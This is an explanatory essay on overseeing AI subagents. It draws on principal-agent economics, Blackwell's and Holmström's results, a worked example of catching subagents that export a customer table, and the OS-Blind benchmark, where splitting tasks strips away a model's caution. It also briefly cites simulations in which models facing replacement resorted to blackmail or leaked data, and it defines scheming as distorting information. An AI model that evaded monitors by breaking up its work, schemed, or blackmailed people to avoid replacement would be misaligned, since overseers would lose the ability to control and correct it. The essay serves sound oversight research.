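# Supervising AI subagents: does seeing the whole plan improve oversight?

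## What are the global plan, the supervisor and the subagents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions. It runs a command, searches the web or edits a file, reads the result, and then picks the next action. An agent often splits a large task and gives the parts to other agents. The agent that assigns the parts and combines the results is the orchestrator, and each agent that carries out a part is a subagent. The coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI can both work this way. The supervisor is whoever oversees what the subagents do, whether human or AI. It is often the orchestrator, but it can also be a monitor, which is a person or model that checks the work without assigning any of it.

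A supervisor who knows the whole plan sometimes oversees the parts better than one who sees only a single step or a single agent. However, orchestrators usually know the plan but see very little of the work.

Economists and lawyers have long studied delegated work, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI agents. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to put in a new kitchen, and the builder brings in an electrician and a plumber. The homeowner is the principal, the party who wants the work and delegates it. The builder is her agent and also the supervisor of the two trades. If the electrician skips a test on a cable that the plasterer covers the next morning, that is a hidden action, because the homeowner cannot observe it and the builder was probably elsewhere. The electrician may also have hidden information, such as knowing that he has never wired an induction hob or that the old fuse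 board will not carry one. Moral hazard is the textbook term for the trouble that comes from hidden action, and adverse selection is the term for the trouble that comes from what an agent knows about itself before anyone hires it. The agency loss is the gap between the kitchen the homeowner wanted and the worse one she gets. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, uses the wider term agency costs, which also covers what the principal spends on structuring and monitoring the agent's work.

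The builder knows the plan, which puts wiring before plaster and plaster before cupboards. He can see from it that the electrician must test the cable before Thursday, but not whether the electrician has done so.

### How an orchestrator hands out work

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes the exchange. The orchestrator calls a tool and writes a prompt, which is the only thing it passes to the subagent. Any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs must therefore be in the prompt. The subagent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) containing its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and, normally, a file of project conventions. The window does not include the orchestrator's instructions, conversation with the user or tool results.

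The subagent may now open dozens of files and run many commands, but it sends only a final message summarizing its work back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may shorten that summary further when it answers the user.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that takes the scheme further. Each delegation consists of an instruction, a selected context, a set of tools and a choice of model. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and never works with files or web pages itself. It typically receives a concise summary of the result, artifacts such as files or references, and, if the subagent's execution fails, error messages or logs. That condition matters for oversight because a subagent that goes wrong without any visible failure sends back a tidy summary, and the scheme doesn't require it to attach the log.

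Developers chose this narrow channel on purpose. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding assistant Codex, explains that a model becomes less reliable when test logs, stack traces and exploration notes bury the requirements and decisions in its main conversation. Codex therefore moves the noisy work into subagents, and the main agent keeps to requirements, decisions and final outputs. The designers wanted to keep those details away from the main agent, so it is hard to treat their absence as a defect that the next version will fix.

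The channel is wider in some cases. Anthropic offers forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of the whole conversation. Subagents with a messaging tool can write to other named agents in the session. An orchestrator can also reopen most kinds of finished subagent, with the full history intact, and ask a follow-up question. But even a fork returns only a final message, without its intermediate steps.

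### Who sees what

A supervisor may see any of five things: the user's goal, the plan (the subtasks, their order and their dependencies), each subagent's actions, each subagent's reasoning, and the outcomes. The goal and the plan together make up the global plan. Some systems write it out explicitly. In *SemaClaw*, a framework for personal AI agents by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a language model first draws up a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and a deterministic program then runs the tasks in that order. Zhu and colleagues wanted this partly because developers had met "pseudo-orchestration", in which the nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a breakdown that anybody could check. A second supervisor may then have no plan to read.

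An orchestrator can also lose its plan. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system truncates its context window if it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Actions and their results together make up a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run. Ruan and colleagues write it as a sequence

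τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the state of the system at each step, including the accumulated history, a is the action the agent takes, and o is what comes back from the environment. Reasoning has no symbol of its own in the sequence. A trajectory contains the agent's reasoning only if the developer logs it.

A subagent's statement that all tests pass is a report of the outcome, which is the test results themselves. An orchestrator without its own tools must rely on such reports and any files that come with them.

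The table shows the usual case for a subagent that is not a fork. A single-step monitor checks one action at a time, while a whole-trajectory monitor reads a finished or growing record, which here is the record of one subagent.

| Observer | User's goal | Plan | Subagent's actions | Subagent's reasoning | Outcomes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator | Yes | Yes, and usually wrote it | Only what the final report mentions | Only what the final report mentions | As reported, plus any files that come back |
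| Subagent | Only what its prompt repeats | Its own part | Its own, in full | Its own | Those of its own part |
| Single-step monitor | Only if someone supplies it | Only if someone supplies it | One at a time | At most, the reasoning for that step | At most, the immediate result |
| Whole-trajectory monitor | Only what the subagent's prompt repeats | That subagent's part | All those in the run | Where the log includes it | Those that appear in the record |

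The orchestrator and the whole-trajectory monitor see nearly opposite sets of information. The orchestrator has the global plan but sees almost nothing in the middle columns, where the monitor sees most. Each has information the other lacks, so "more context" can mean adding either the global plan or the information in the middle columns.

A developer can join the two. Anthropic stores each subagent's transcript in its own file, and the application running the agents can identify messages from inside a subagent. OpenAI lets the user open and inspect each agent's thread. Information that the orchestrator does not receive is therefore often still on disk, where someone else can read it. A monitor with access to all the transcripts, including the orchestrator's, would have an entry in every column.

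People who debug these systems seem to want both views. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers about diagnosing systems in which one central agent directs the rest. The developers asked for an overview of each run first, but also insisted on access to the raw messages and logs behind it. The sample is small, and the developers were looking for bugs rather than misconduct, but the interviews are some evidence that summaries alone aren't enough for experienced readers.

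### Why the supervisor stays partly uninformed

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the gap comes from delegation itself and would appear in any product. Theirs is a position paper that relies on argument and other people's experiments. The argument has two main premises. First, subagents receive task-specific inputs (their own prompts, sometimes their own tools, and whatever they find along the way) that do not automatically reach the orchestrator or the other agents at the moment a subagent acts. Second, fully informing the orchestrator would require the system to expose every intermediate step of every agent, and the orchestrator to process all of it. They conclude that the supervisor does not directly observe, at the time, some task-relevant information about what a subagent had to work with and what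 it did with it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that supervision takes a lot of resources, for reasons that differ between human and AI supervisors. A human has limited time. Checking work stops being practical if it takes longer than doing the work, and Rauba and colleagues note that the tasks agents can complete alone had grown from about half an hour of human work to about five hours in the year before they wrote. A human also cannot fully trust the reasoning that a model writes down, since it may not match what produced the answer. Time matters less for an AI supervisor, which can be run for longer, but it is limited in how much it can read and use at once. Supervision is also harder for both because some of a model's computation never appears as text.

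I think their modest conclusion that something relevant goes unobserved is correct, but that doesn't mean the missing information would have changed the supervisor's decision. Similarly, a builder doesn't know which screwdriver the electrician used, and this makes no difference to the homeowner.

Rauba and colleagues accept that an information gap can be harmless, but argue that it becomes a problem once the agents' goals conflict with the principal's. They define scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information to serve a conflicting goal. As evidence, they cite simulations in which models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Most of this work concerns a human overseeing a model, so Rauba and colleagues fairly describe their extension to models overseeing other models as forward-looking.

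I would put less weight on conflicting goals than they do. A subagent that searches the wrong folder and reports that it found nothing is truthful according to its own record, but it still misleads the orchestrator. Kolt makes the general point that the usual worry with human agents is motivation, whereas the problem with AI agents is often competence, especially on tasks unlike anything in the training data. Because agency loss can happen without any scheming, a supervisor who looks only for disloyalty will miss a good part of it.

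Rauba and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that better systems will close the gap by letting a supervisor observe everything its subagents do. First, models store information and carry out computations in internal representations that nobody can yet read reliably, so even full access to a subagent's internal states would not guarantee a sound inference about its intent. Second, even if the gap could be closed in principle, they expect it to persist in practice because monitoring takes resources. If it didn't, they say, there would be little reason to delegate.

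The reply about the burden of reading seems to me the better one, though its last step overstates the case, because people delegate for other reasons too. Anthropic lists parallel work, specialised instructions and restricted tools among the benefits of subagents, and all of these would remain if reading took no effort. Still, an orchestrator that read every line of twenty subagents' work would lose most of what it gained by keeping its own context clean. The gap will shrink as reading gets easier, but the objection holds only if it disappears.

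### Where the comparison with employees strains

The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay for results, which Rauba and colleagues illustrate with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether a worker works hard or shirks, only whether heFinds gold worth $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the probability of the large find from 1/3 to 2/3. On a fixed wage the worker gains nothing by effort, so he shirks, the owner pays as little as possible (zero, in this stylised case), and expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. Suppose the owner instead offers a bonus b for the large find only. If effort costs the worker c, he will work hard, without being watched, when 2/3 b − c ≥ 1/3 b, or b ≥ 3c. With a bonus of $100 the owner expects 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433. (Rauba and colleagues give $100 as the smallest bonus that works. The effort cost of 10 in their figure would make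 it $30 by this formula, but either bonus raises expected profit.)

Subagents earn no wages, which Kolt thinks undermines conventional economic incentive design, since bonuses and penalties rely on a self-interest that AI agents arguably lack. Developers might build in self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem incentives are meant to solve. Enforcement after the fact has a similar limitation, because fines, prison and a ruined reputation deter only an agent that cares about them.

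Rauba and colleagues answer that models may fit the description of maximisers better than people do, because developers train them to optimise objective functions. That may be so, but the incentive then acts during training, not during the task. A bonus influences an employee while he decides how hard to dig, whereas training shapes a model's dispositions before the orchestrator writes the prompt, and the orchestrator has no equivalent of a bonus to offer during the task. Rauba and colleagues also doubt that reward signals in training are enough, since those signals have not prevented goals such as self-preservation from emerging.

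Part of the economic toolkit does survive. In the theory of mechanism design, which studies how to set rules for people with private information, agent i's payoff is

v_i = u_i(x, θ_i) + m_i,

where θ_i is what the agent privately knows about itself, x is the outcome that the rules select, and m_i is a payment or penalty. The payment term has no clear counterpart for a subagent. The rules about outcomes do. Anthropic lets a developer give a reviewing subagent tools for reading and searching only, and such a subagent cannot alter a file whatever its dispositions are. No employer can restrict a worker so completely.

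There is also no contract. Rauba and colleagues concede that the idea of a contract is ill-defined for language models, and that this blurs the line between what an agent hides before it is hired and what it hides afterwards. They suggest treating public release as the moment of hiring. This works tolerably well for a company and its model, but it offers little guidance on a subagent that an orchestrator has just started.

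Under the law of agency, as Kolt explains, an agent may generally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Current products handle consent differently. Codex, according to OpenAI, starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model decides when to start subagents and how many, with default limits of twenty at once and three layers deep. The law of human agency does not settle whether a subagent should have to disclose information only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal. Kolt raises this question because the human may know far less than the orchestrator about what the subagent is doing.

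Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an "isolated Claude instance". It may run on the same model as the orchestrator that started it. If so, the two may overlook the same things, whereas a builder's electrician and plumber have different training and different blind spots. Copies also have an advantage over human workers, because testing one provides evidence about all of them. Kolt points out that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with humans.

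If incentives are weak, oversight depends more on monitoring, and Kolt is wary of relying on it. Even human agents can rarely be monitored completely, because principals often hire them for skills the principals lack. A subagent may likewise know things its supervisor does not. AI agents also work too fast and at too large a scale for human oversight alone to keep up, and relying heavily on it would defeat the purpose of using agents. Kolt thinks using AI to monitor AI agents is promising, but the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents, and if people come to trust the arrangement, a failure could do widespread and lasting damage. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so somebody still has to act on them.

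Kolt allows that an AI agent's conduct is arguably more legible than a person's, because developers can have the agent record its activities automatically and in detail, and can often read its intermediate reasoning as well. Unlike the electrician, a subagent usually leaves a transcript of its work, though its written reasoning may run to thousands of words per action and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

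## When does extra information help a supervisor in theory?

An orchestrator usually has the plan but not the subagents' actions, while a whole-trajectory monitor has one subagent's actions but not the plan. Either might supervise better with the information it lacks. Statisticians and economists have worked out when extra information helps, first for someone who only has to make a decision, and later for a principal whose agent responds to how she rewards him.

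### Information that a supervisor can ignore

The basic result, from the statistician David Blackwell, is that a single decision-maker is never worse off for having a signal she can ignore, because she can still do whatever she would have done without it.

Blackwell's theorem compares two sources of information, which he calls experiments. An experiment gives the probability of each possible observation in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever decision a person faces, she can do at least as well with the first as with the second. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took this definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that the first experiment is more informative whenever she could produce the second's observations by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing the true state. In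 1951 he proved the converse only for two possible states. Others extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Economists call the noisier version a garbling. A subagent's final message is a garbling of its transcript if the subagent writes the message from the transcript alone. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that fits this case. Suppose a transcript can look clean, mixed or alarming. The subagent reports "passed" if the transcript looks clean and "failed" if it looks alarming, and tosses a coin to choose between them if it looks mixed.

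| State of the work | Clean transcript | Mixed | Alarming | Message "passed" | Message "failed" |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sound | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Faulty | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% | 75% |

Suppose half of all work is faulty. A supervisor who only wants to guess correctly whether work is faulty will be right 75% of the time with either the message or the transcript, so the transcript doesn't help. It does help if accepting faulty work is four times as bad as redoing sound work. The supervisor should then accept work only if the chance of a fault is below 20%. After the message "passed", the chance is 25%, so a supervisor who sees only the message redoes everything, at an average loss of 0.5 (counting one unnecessary redo as 1). After a clean transcript, the chance is about 14%, so a supervisor who reads transcripts can accept work with a clean one, which lowers the average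 loss to 0.4.

In this setting, a supervisor can't do worse with the transcript than with the message, but how much better they do depends on the decision. The transcript doesn't help a supervisor who would redo the work whatever it contained.

Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. Nobody could normally reconstruct the global plan from one subagent's transcript, or the transcript from the plan, so neither is a garbling of the other, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle whether the orchestrator or the whole-trajectory monitor is better informed. The orchestrator may be better placed to notice that two subagents are doing the same job, while the monitor may be better placed to notice that one of them deleted a test. The theorem does imply that seeing both the plan and the transcript is at least as informative as seeing either alone.

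### When a signal belongs in a contract

Blackwell's decision-maker faces a world that does not react to her, whereas an agent chooses how hard to work after learning how the principal will reward him. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström studied when extra information is still useful in that case. The principal in his model sees the payoff x from the agent's work, which depends partly on luck, but not the agent's effort. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and a bonus that makes him work also exposes him to bad luck. The best contract therefore balances rewarding effort against sparing him the risk.

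Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the simplest version, in which the agent can choose only high effort (H) or low effort (L). If the principal wants high effort, the best contract satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

for every outcome x. Here s(x) is what the agent receives when the outcome is x, and u′ is the extra satisfaction he gets from one more dollar. That satisfaction shrinks as his pay rises, so the left side of the equation is larger when he earns more. The terms f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under high and low effort (strictly, probability densities if x can take any value). Their ratio is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome points to one level of effort over the other. The two multipliers, λ and μ, are both positive. λ reflects the need to make the job attractive enough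 for the agent to accept, and μ reflects the need to make high effort worth his while. If μ were zero, the right side would be constant and so would the wage.

The gold miner described earlier can serve as an example, if we now assume he dislikes risk. Hard work gives a 2/3 chance of a large find and shirking gives 1/3. For a large find, the bracket is 1 − (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so his pay rises above the flat wage. For a small find, it is 1 − (2/3)/(1/3) = −1, so his pay falls below it. If an outcome were equally likely whether he worked or shirked, the bracket would be zero and he would get the flat wage.

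Now let the principal observe a second signal y, such as a supervisor's note on how the agent spent the morning. The condition keeps its form, with the joint probabilities f_L(x, y) and f_H(x, y) in place of the old ones. If the likelihood ratio changes with y, the best contract must depend on y. If it doesn't, the principal can leave y out. That happens when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x),

where e is the agent's effort. The first factor is the probability of x given effort. The second is the probability of y given x, and effort does not appear in it. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to effort, meaning that anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Holmström's informativeness principle is that an extra signal is worth using in a contract exactly when what the principal already observes is not a sufficient statistic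 for the agent's action. "Worth using" has a precise meaning too. It means that a contract using y can make both the principal and the agent strictly better off.

Holmström illustrates a worthless signal with burglary insurance. Good locks make a break-in less likely, but suppose they have no effect on how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible after any break-in, to encourage the customer to fit good locks, and pay the rest of the loss, however large. The size of the loss is accurately known, easy to check and important to everyone involved, but it adds no information about the locks once the insurer knows that a break-in happened.

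A signal can also be valuable if it describes only the agent's circumstances, because it can help the principal interpret the outcome. In Holmström's repair example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine also contains a component he can't control. If the principal can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control than when his own part failed after the same running time. The principal can also get a given level of effort from him at lower cost.

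Holmström shows that a very noisy signal need not do more harm than good by adding risk to the agent's pay, because the principal can give it a correspondingly small weight. Even casual supervision has some value if it costs nothing, though that value may be tiny. He also describes two arrangements that require less monitoring but remain informative: the principal can look at y only when the outcome is bad, or decide at random whether to look. An orchestrator that opens a transcript only after a failed test is using the first arrangement.

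*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper, describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard. The principle still has conditions. Holmström's proof assumes that the agent has a single best response to the original contract, which he admitted was hard to verify except in specific problems. If the principal considers only simple contracts, such as a fixed rate of commission, an informative signal may not improve them. Holmström's later work with Paul Milgrom considers agents with several tasks. Paying a salesperson for quantity, which the firm can measure perfectly, draws effort away from the firm's reputation, which it can hardly measure, so the firm may do best to pay no bonus for quantity.

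Subagents earn no wages, so the part of the theory about payment has little direct use for an orchestrator. The test for a sufficient statistic is still useful because it concerns only what the evidence reveals about an action. In Holmström's model, the principal designed the contract to produce high effort and knows that it will, so she isn't really trying to find out what the agent did, even though the penalties look like the conclusions of an investigation. A supervisor of subagents has no such contract and needs to find out what they did.

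### Shared results and shared bad luck

Holmström considered groups of agents in a second paper, *Moral hazard in teams* (1982). Border's 2004 notes on that paper, which share its title, describe the problem as how to pay team members when nobody can observe individual effort, only the team's total output. Output depends on everyone's effort, so many combinations of effort produce the same total. If two people dig ten metres of trench, they may have dug five each, or one may have dug nine.

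This causes a problem even when luck plays no part. Suppose the members divide the whole output x among themselves, and member i receives s_i(x). Each will work the efficient amount only if he receives the full value of the last unit he produces, so that s_i′(x) = 1 for everyone. But the shares add up to x, so when output rises by one dollar they can rise by only one dollar in total, while a team of three would need them to rise by three. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) recounts Holmström's solution for members who don't mind risk, which is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the output. An outsider can then keep what the team forfeits when output is low. For members who do mind risk, Rasmusen analyses what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them after a bad result. The threat is effective in his model, and it also shows how little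 a joint result reveals about who was at fault.

Subagents don't divide any output, but their supervisor has the same difficulty assigning blame. Suppose three subagents each write one part of a report, each has an independent 10% chance of making an error, and the report fails if any part is wrong. It fails about 27% of the time. After a failure, the probability that each subagent made an error rises from 10% to 37%, so the supervisor knows that something went wrong but not where. Testing each part separately would help locate the error, but checking the final output more often would not.

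When each agent's result is visible separately, comparing them can remove bad luck that they share. Write agent i's result as

x_i = e_i + η + ε_i,

where e_i is its effort, η is a shock that affects everyone equally, and ε_i is luck that affects only agent i. Suppose a subagent takes 40 minutes over a search that usually takes ten. Alone, that looks suspicious. If nineteen others with similar searches averaged 38 minutes, a slow search service is the likelier explanation. If they averaged ten, the delay belongs to this subagent.

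The gain is easy to work out if the other agents are all working as expected. Let the shared shock have variance τ² and each agent's own luck have variance σ². The noise in a single result then has variance τ² + σ². Subtracting the average of the other n − 1 results removes τ² and leaves σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)), because the others' own luck does not cancel completely. With twenty agents, the penalty for comparing is only about 5% of σ². With two agents it is 100%, so plain subtraction is worthwhile only if the shared shock varies more than each agent's own luck. (A supervisor who gives the comparison the right weight, which may be small, never loses by it.)

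In Holmström's 1982 analysis, competition between agents is valuable only because it gives the principal information. For simple shared shocks like η, the contract needs only the agent's own result and the group's average. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, add that pay based on relative performance adjusts automatically when conditions change for everyone, and that it works better than individual schemes when the environment is very uncertain.

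A supervisor can use such a comparison only if it sees several agents and knows which of them have similar work. The global plan shows which tasks are similar. Without the plan, a monitor with twenty transcripts might compare a subagent renaming files with one tracing a fault through an unfamiliar program.

Comparing subagents also filters out any fault they share, and subagents that run on the same model may share faults. If all twenty misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, none of them stands out, and comparison can't distinguish the error from a slow search service that affects them all.

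The formula leaves out some problems that arise in human teams. Holmström notes that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or encourage collusion. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, analyse a firm whose workers depend on one another and which can measure both individual and team performance. Using both measures would be cheapest if every worker could count on the others. But a team bonus makes each worker's pay depend on colleagues whose effort he is unsure about, and the firm must compensate him for that doubt. The firm therefore typically does better by paying some workers on individual performance alone, even though this discards statistically relevant information that is true and free in the model.

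### An exported customer table

An example with invented figures shows how knowing the plan can help a supervisor interpret a single observed action. Suppose 1% of subagents misbehave, and the plan calls for exporting a customer table in 20% of subtasks. Honest subagents always export the table when the plan calls for it and do so 0.5% of the time otherwise, perhaps because they misread an instruction. Misbehaving subagents export it 20% of the time regardless of the plan. The expected numbers for 100,000 subtasks are as follows.

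| What happened | Misbehaving | Honest | Share misbehaving |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Plan called for export, table exported | 40 | 19,800 | 0.2% |
| Plan called for export, table not exported | 160 | 0 | 100% |
| Plan did not call for export, table exported | 160 | 396 | 28.8% |
| Plan did not call for export, table not exported | 640 | 78,804 | 0.8% |

A single-step monitor that sees only the export cannot distinguish the first row from the third. Of the 20,396 exports it sees, 200 come from misbehaving subagents, or about 1%, the same as the rate before any observation. Honest subagents export the table 20.4% of the time overall and misbehaving ones 20%, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

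If the supervisor knows the plan did not call for the export, the ratio becomes 20% to 0.5%, or 40 to 1. The odds of misbehaviour rise from 1:99 to 40:99, a probability of about 29%, which is a reason for concern. If the supervisor knows the plan did call for the export, the ratio becomes 20% to 100%, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.2%, so the export is mildly reassuring.

The plan alone is no better than the export alone. It calls for an export in 20% of subtasks whether the subagent is honest or misbehaving, so an orchestrator that sees only the plan also stays at 1%. Like the component that failed in the repair example, the plan is evidence about the circumstances. It called for 98% of the exports by honest subagents and 20% of those by misbehaving ones. The distribution of the plan (y) given the export (x) therefore depends on the subagent's conduct. In Holmström's terms,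 the export is not a sufficient statistic for the pair, so the plan is worth having.

A monitor that knows the plan can also treat an omission as evidence. The second row contains subagents that should have exported the table and didn't, and a monitor without the plan cannot detect them. The 100% figure depends on the assumption that honest subagents never forget, but an omission would still be evidence if they sometimes did.

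A supervisor who investigates every export needs 20,396 investigations to find 200 misbehaving subagents, or about 102 for each one found. A supervisor who can see the plan and investigates only the exports it did not call for needs 556 investigations to find 160, or about three and a half for each. Most of those 556 subagents are honest, so an unplanned export is a good reason to investigate a subagent but a poor reason to shut it down without investigating. Investigating the omissions as well brings the number found to 320. The other 680 misbehaving subagents did what the plan required in these subtasks, so comparing their actions with the plan does not expose them.

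The 29% depends heavily on how closely honest subagents follow the plan. It would fall to about 9% if they made unplanned exports 2% of the time instead of 0.5%, and rise to about 67% if they did so 0.1% of the time. So a departure from a detailed plan is weak evidence when honest subagents often improvise, which they may have to do when the plan is wrong.

The plan is useless for detecting a different form of misbehaviour. Suppose misbehaving subagents export the table as often as honest ones do, always when the plan calls for it and 0.5% of the time otherwise. They differ only in where they send it. A misbehaving subagent sends 90% of its exports to an outside address, and an honest one sends 0.1% of its exports there by mistake. These rates are the same whether or not the plan called for the export. Suppose also that the monitor can see the address.

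An export to an outside address now means misbehaviour with a probability of

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%.

If the monitor then learns that the plan didn't call for the export, it has to multiply both 0.9 and 0.001 by 0.005, because both kinds of subagent make unplanned exports at that rate. The 0.005 cancels, so the answer is still 90%, as it is for a planned export. The export and its address together are a sufficient statistic for the subagent's conduct, so the plan now adds no information, like the size of the burglary loss. A developer who wanted to catch this kind of misbehaviour would gain more from logging addresses than from sending the monitor the plan.

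### What the results assume

These results assume that reading the extra information takes no time or effort. Holmström states that an informative signal has positive value if the principal can obtain it and build it into the contract at no cost. That condition is nearly true of looking up one line of a plan, but not of reading twenty transcripts.

The signal must also be true, or at least wrong in ways the supervisor knows about. Suppose the orchestrator has added an export to 1% of the subtasks that originally had none, and the monitor still has the old plan. Honest subagents will carry out those exports. The true probability of misbehaviour after an apparently unplanned export falls from 29% to about 12%, but the monitor will keep using 29%. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't cover this mistake, because his decision-maker knows how each state of the world produces her observations.

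Deliberate distortion is harder to correct for. Holmström encountered it in his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate with twenty to thirty factories, where he had to collect data for a planning model of the whole company. The model had thousands of variables covering the factories' production, investments and dependencies on one another, so it was about as global a plan as a company could have. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get them the resources they hoped for. Holmström concluded that the project was misguided, partly because of this gaming and partly because even well-intentioned people would have struggled to provide good data. He proposed small models to help each factory with its own planning, and these had some success.

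Holmström's contract also requires the principal to commit to her response, because she must cut the pay of an agent who was unlucky even though she knows he worked hard. A supervisor who reacts differently from what the agent expected may get different behaviour.

Finally, the supervisor must be reliable enough to use the signal properly. Blackwell's decision-maker always makes the best choice her information allows. A monitor that treated every unplanned export as proof of misbehaviour would accuse an honest subagent in 396 of 556 cases. It could not have singled out those subagents without the plan.

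## What does a monitor miss when it sees one step or one agent?

Suppose the plumber cuts a notch in a floor joist for a pipe, and the electrician later drills the same joist for a cable. Each cut is within the limit for a single cut, but together they leave the joist too weak to support the floor. Two inspectors who each check only one trade's work will both approve what they see. The builder could have seen the conflict in his drawings before either trade arrived.

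In the customer-table example, a monitor without the plan missed actions that were wrong in their context. With the joist, neither cut is wrong and the harm comes only from the combination. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this for a user who splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to q_k. The requests together are enough to accomplish the goal, but no single request is:

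q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but q_i ⊭ h for every i.

A monitor that reads only the latest message m_t then has almost no evidence of the goal, even when the last request arrives. A monitor that has also read the earlier record τ_{t−1} may have nearly conclusive evidence:

P(h | m_t) ≈ 0, but P(h | τ_{t−1}, m_t) → 1.

The plumber and the electrician meant no harm. An orchestrator can likewise hide a danger by accident when it splits an honest task.

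### Innocent instructions in OS-Blind

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) tests agents on honest tasks of this kind. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, contains 300 tasks with innocent instructions for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In 159 tasks, the danger comes from something the agent encounters, such as a phishing page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from doing what the user asked, such as forwarding a document that happens to contain passwords. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy feedback from a text file into a student's essay, but the file is full of insults.

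Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run produced a harm they had specified in advance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, caused harm in 73.0% of tasks. They then tested the same model in CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator splits the task and an operator carries out each subtask on the screen. With GPT-5 as orchestrator and Claude as operator, the figure rose to 92.7%. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for each category of task.

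| System | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks refused in all three runs |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone | 219 (73.0%) | 74 |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as operator | 278 (92.7%) | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles | 272 (90.7%) | 2 |

GPT-5 can't be the main cause of the increase, because the figure is nearly as high with Claude in both roles.

The step limits were unequal, however. Claude on its own had 15 steps per task, while CoAct-1 allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each, or 25 in all, which gave it more chances to do harm. But Claude on its own refused 74 tasks in every run, nearly always at the first step, so a longer run would not have changed those. Of the tasks it attempted, only 7 ended without harm. If extra steps had made all 7 harmful, it would have caused harm in 226 tasks, or 75.3%, still far below 92.7%.

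In CoAct-1, the operator received its subtask and screenshots, while the orchestrator received the user's instruction. The orchestrator also had some information about the screen, since one of its subtasks mentions the subject line of the open email and the menu beside the Reply button. The orchestrator made almost all of the refusals, before it handed out any subtask. Claude refused hardly anything as operator, although the same model had refused 74 tasks when it worked alone.

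### Joining the subtasks together again

Ding and colleagues suspected that the operator no longer understood what the user wanted. To test this, they took 43 tasks that Claude had refused in all three runs when working alone and that CoAct-1 had never refused. They then ran Claude alone on these tasks, changing only its prompt.

| Prompt | Tasks ending in harm |
| :- | -: |
| User's original instruction | 12 of 43 (27.9%) |
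| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined together | 34 of 43 (79.1%) |
| Instruction that Claude reconstructed from the subtasks | 37 of 43 (about 86%) |

The rate for the original instruction isn't zero because Claude doesn't refuse consistently. Ding and colleagues picked tasks that Claude had refused three times out of three, but it would probably comply with some of them on a rerun, so 27.9% is the fair figure for comparison.

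Showing the model every subtask at once did not restore its caution. The third prompt provides evidence against one possible explanation, that a long list of detailed steps encourages a model to follow them without thinking about their purpose. Ding and colleagues gave Claude the joined subtasks and the first screenshot, asked it to infer what the user wanted, and used its answer as the new instruction. This instruction was high-level, like the original, but Claude still went ahead on 37 tasks. Something in the user's own words had made Claude cautious, and it couldn't recover this from the orchestrator's version.

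A supervisor with all the subtasks may therefore still lack the global plan, which includes the user's goal. Rereading the subtasks cannot recover what the orchestrator left out, as with a garbled signal in Blackwell's theorem. The obvious remedy is to give the operator both the user's instruction and its subtask. None of the three prompts combined the two, so the experiment doesn't establish how well this would work.

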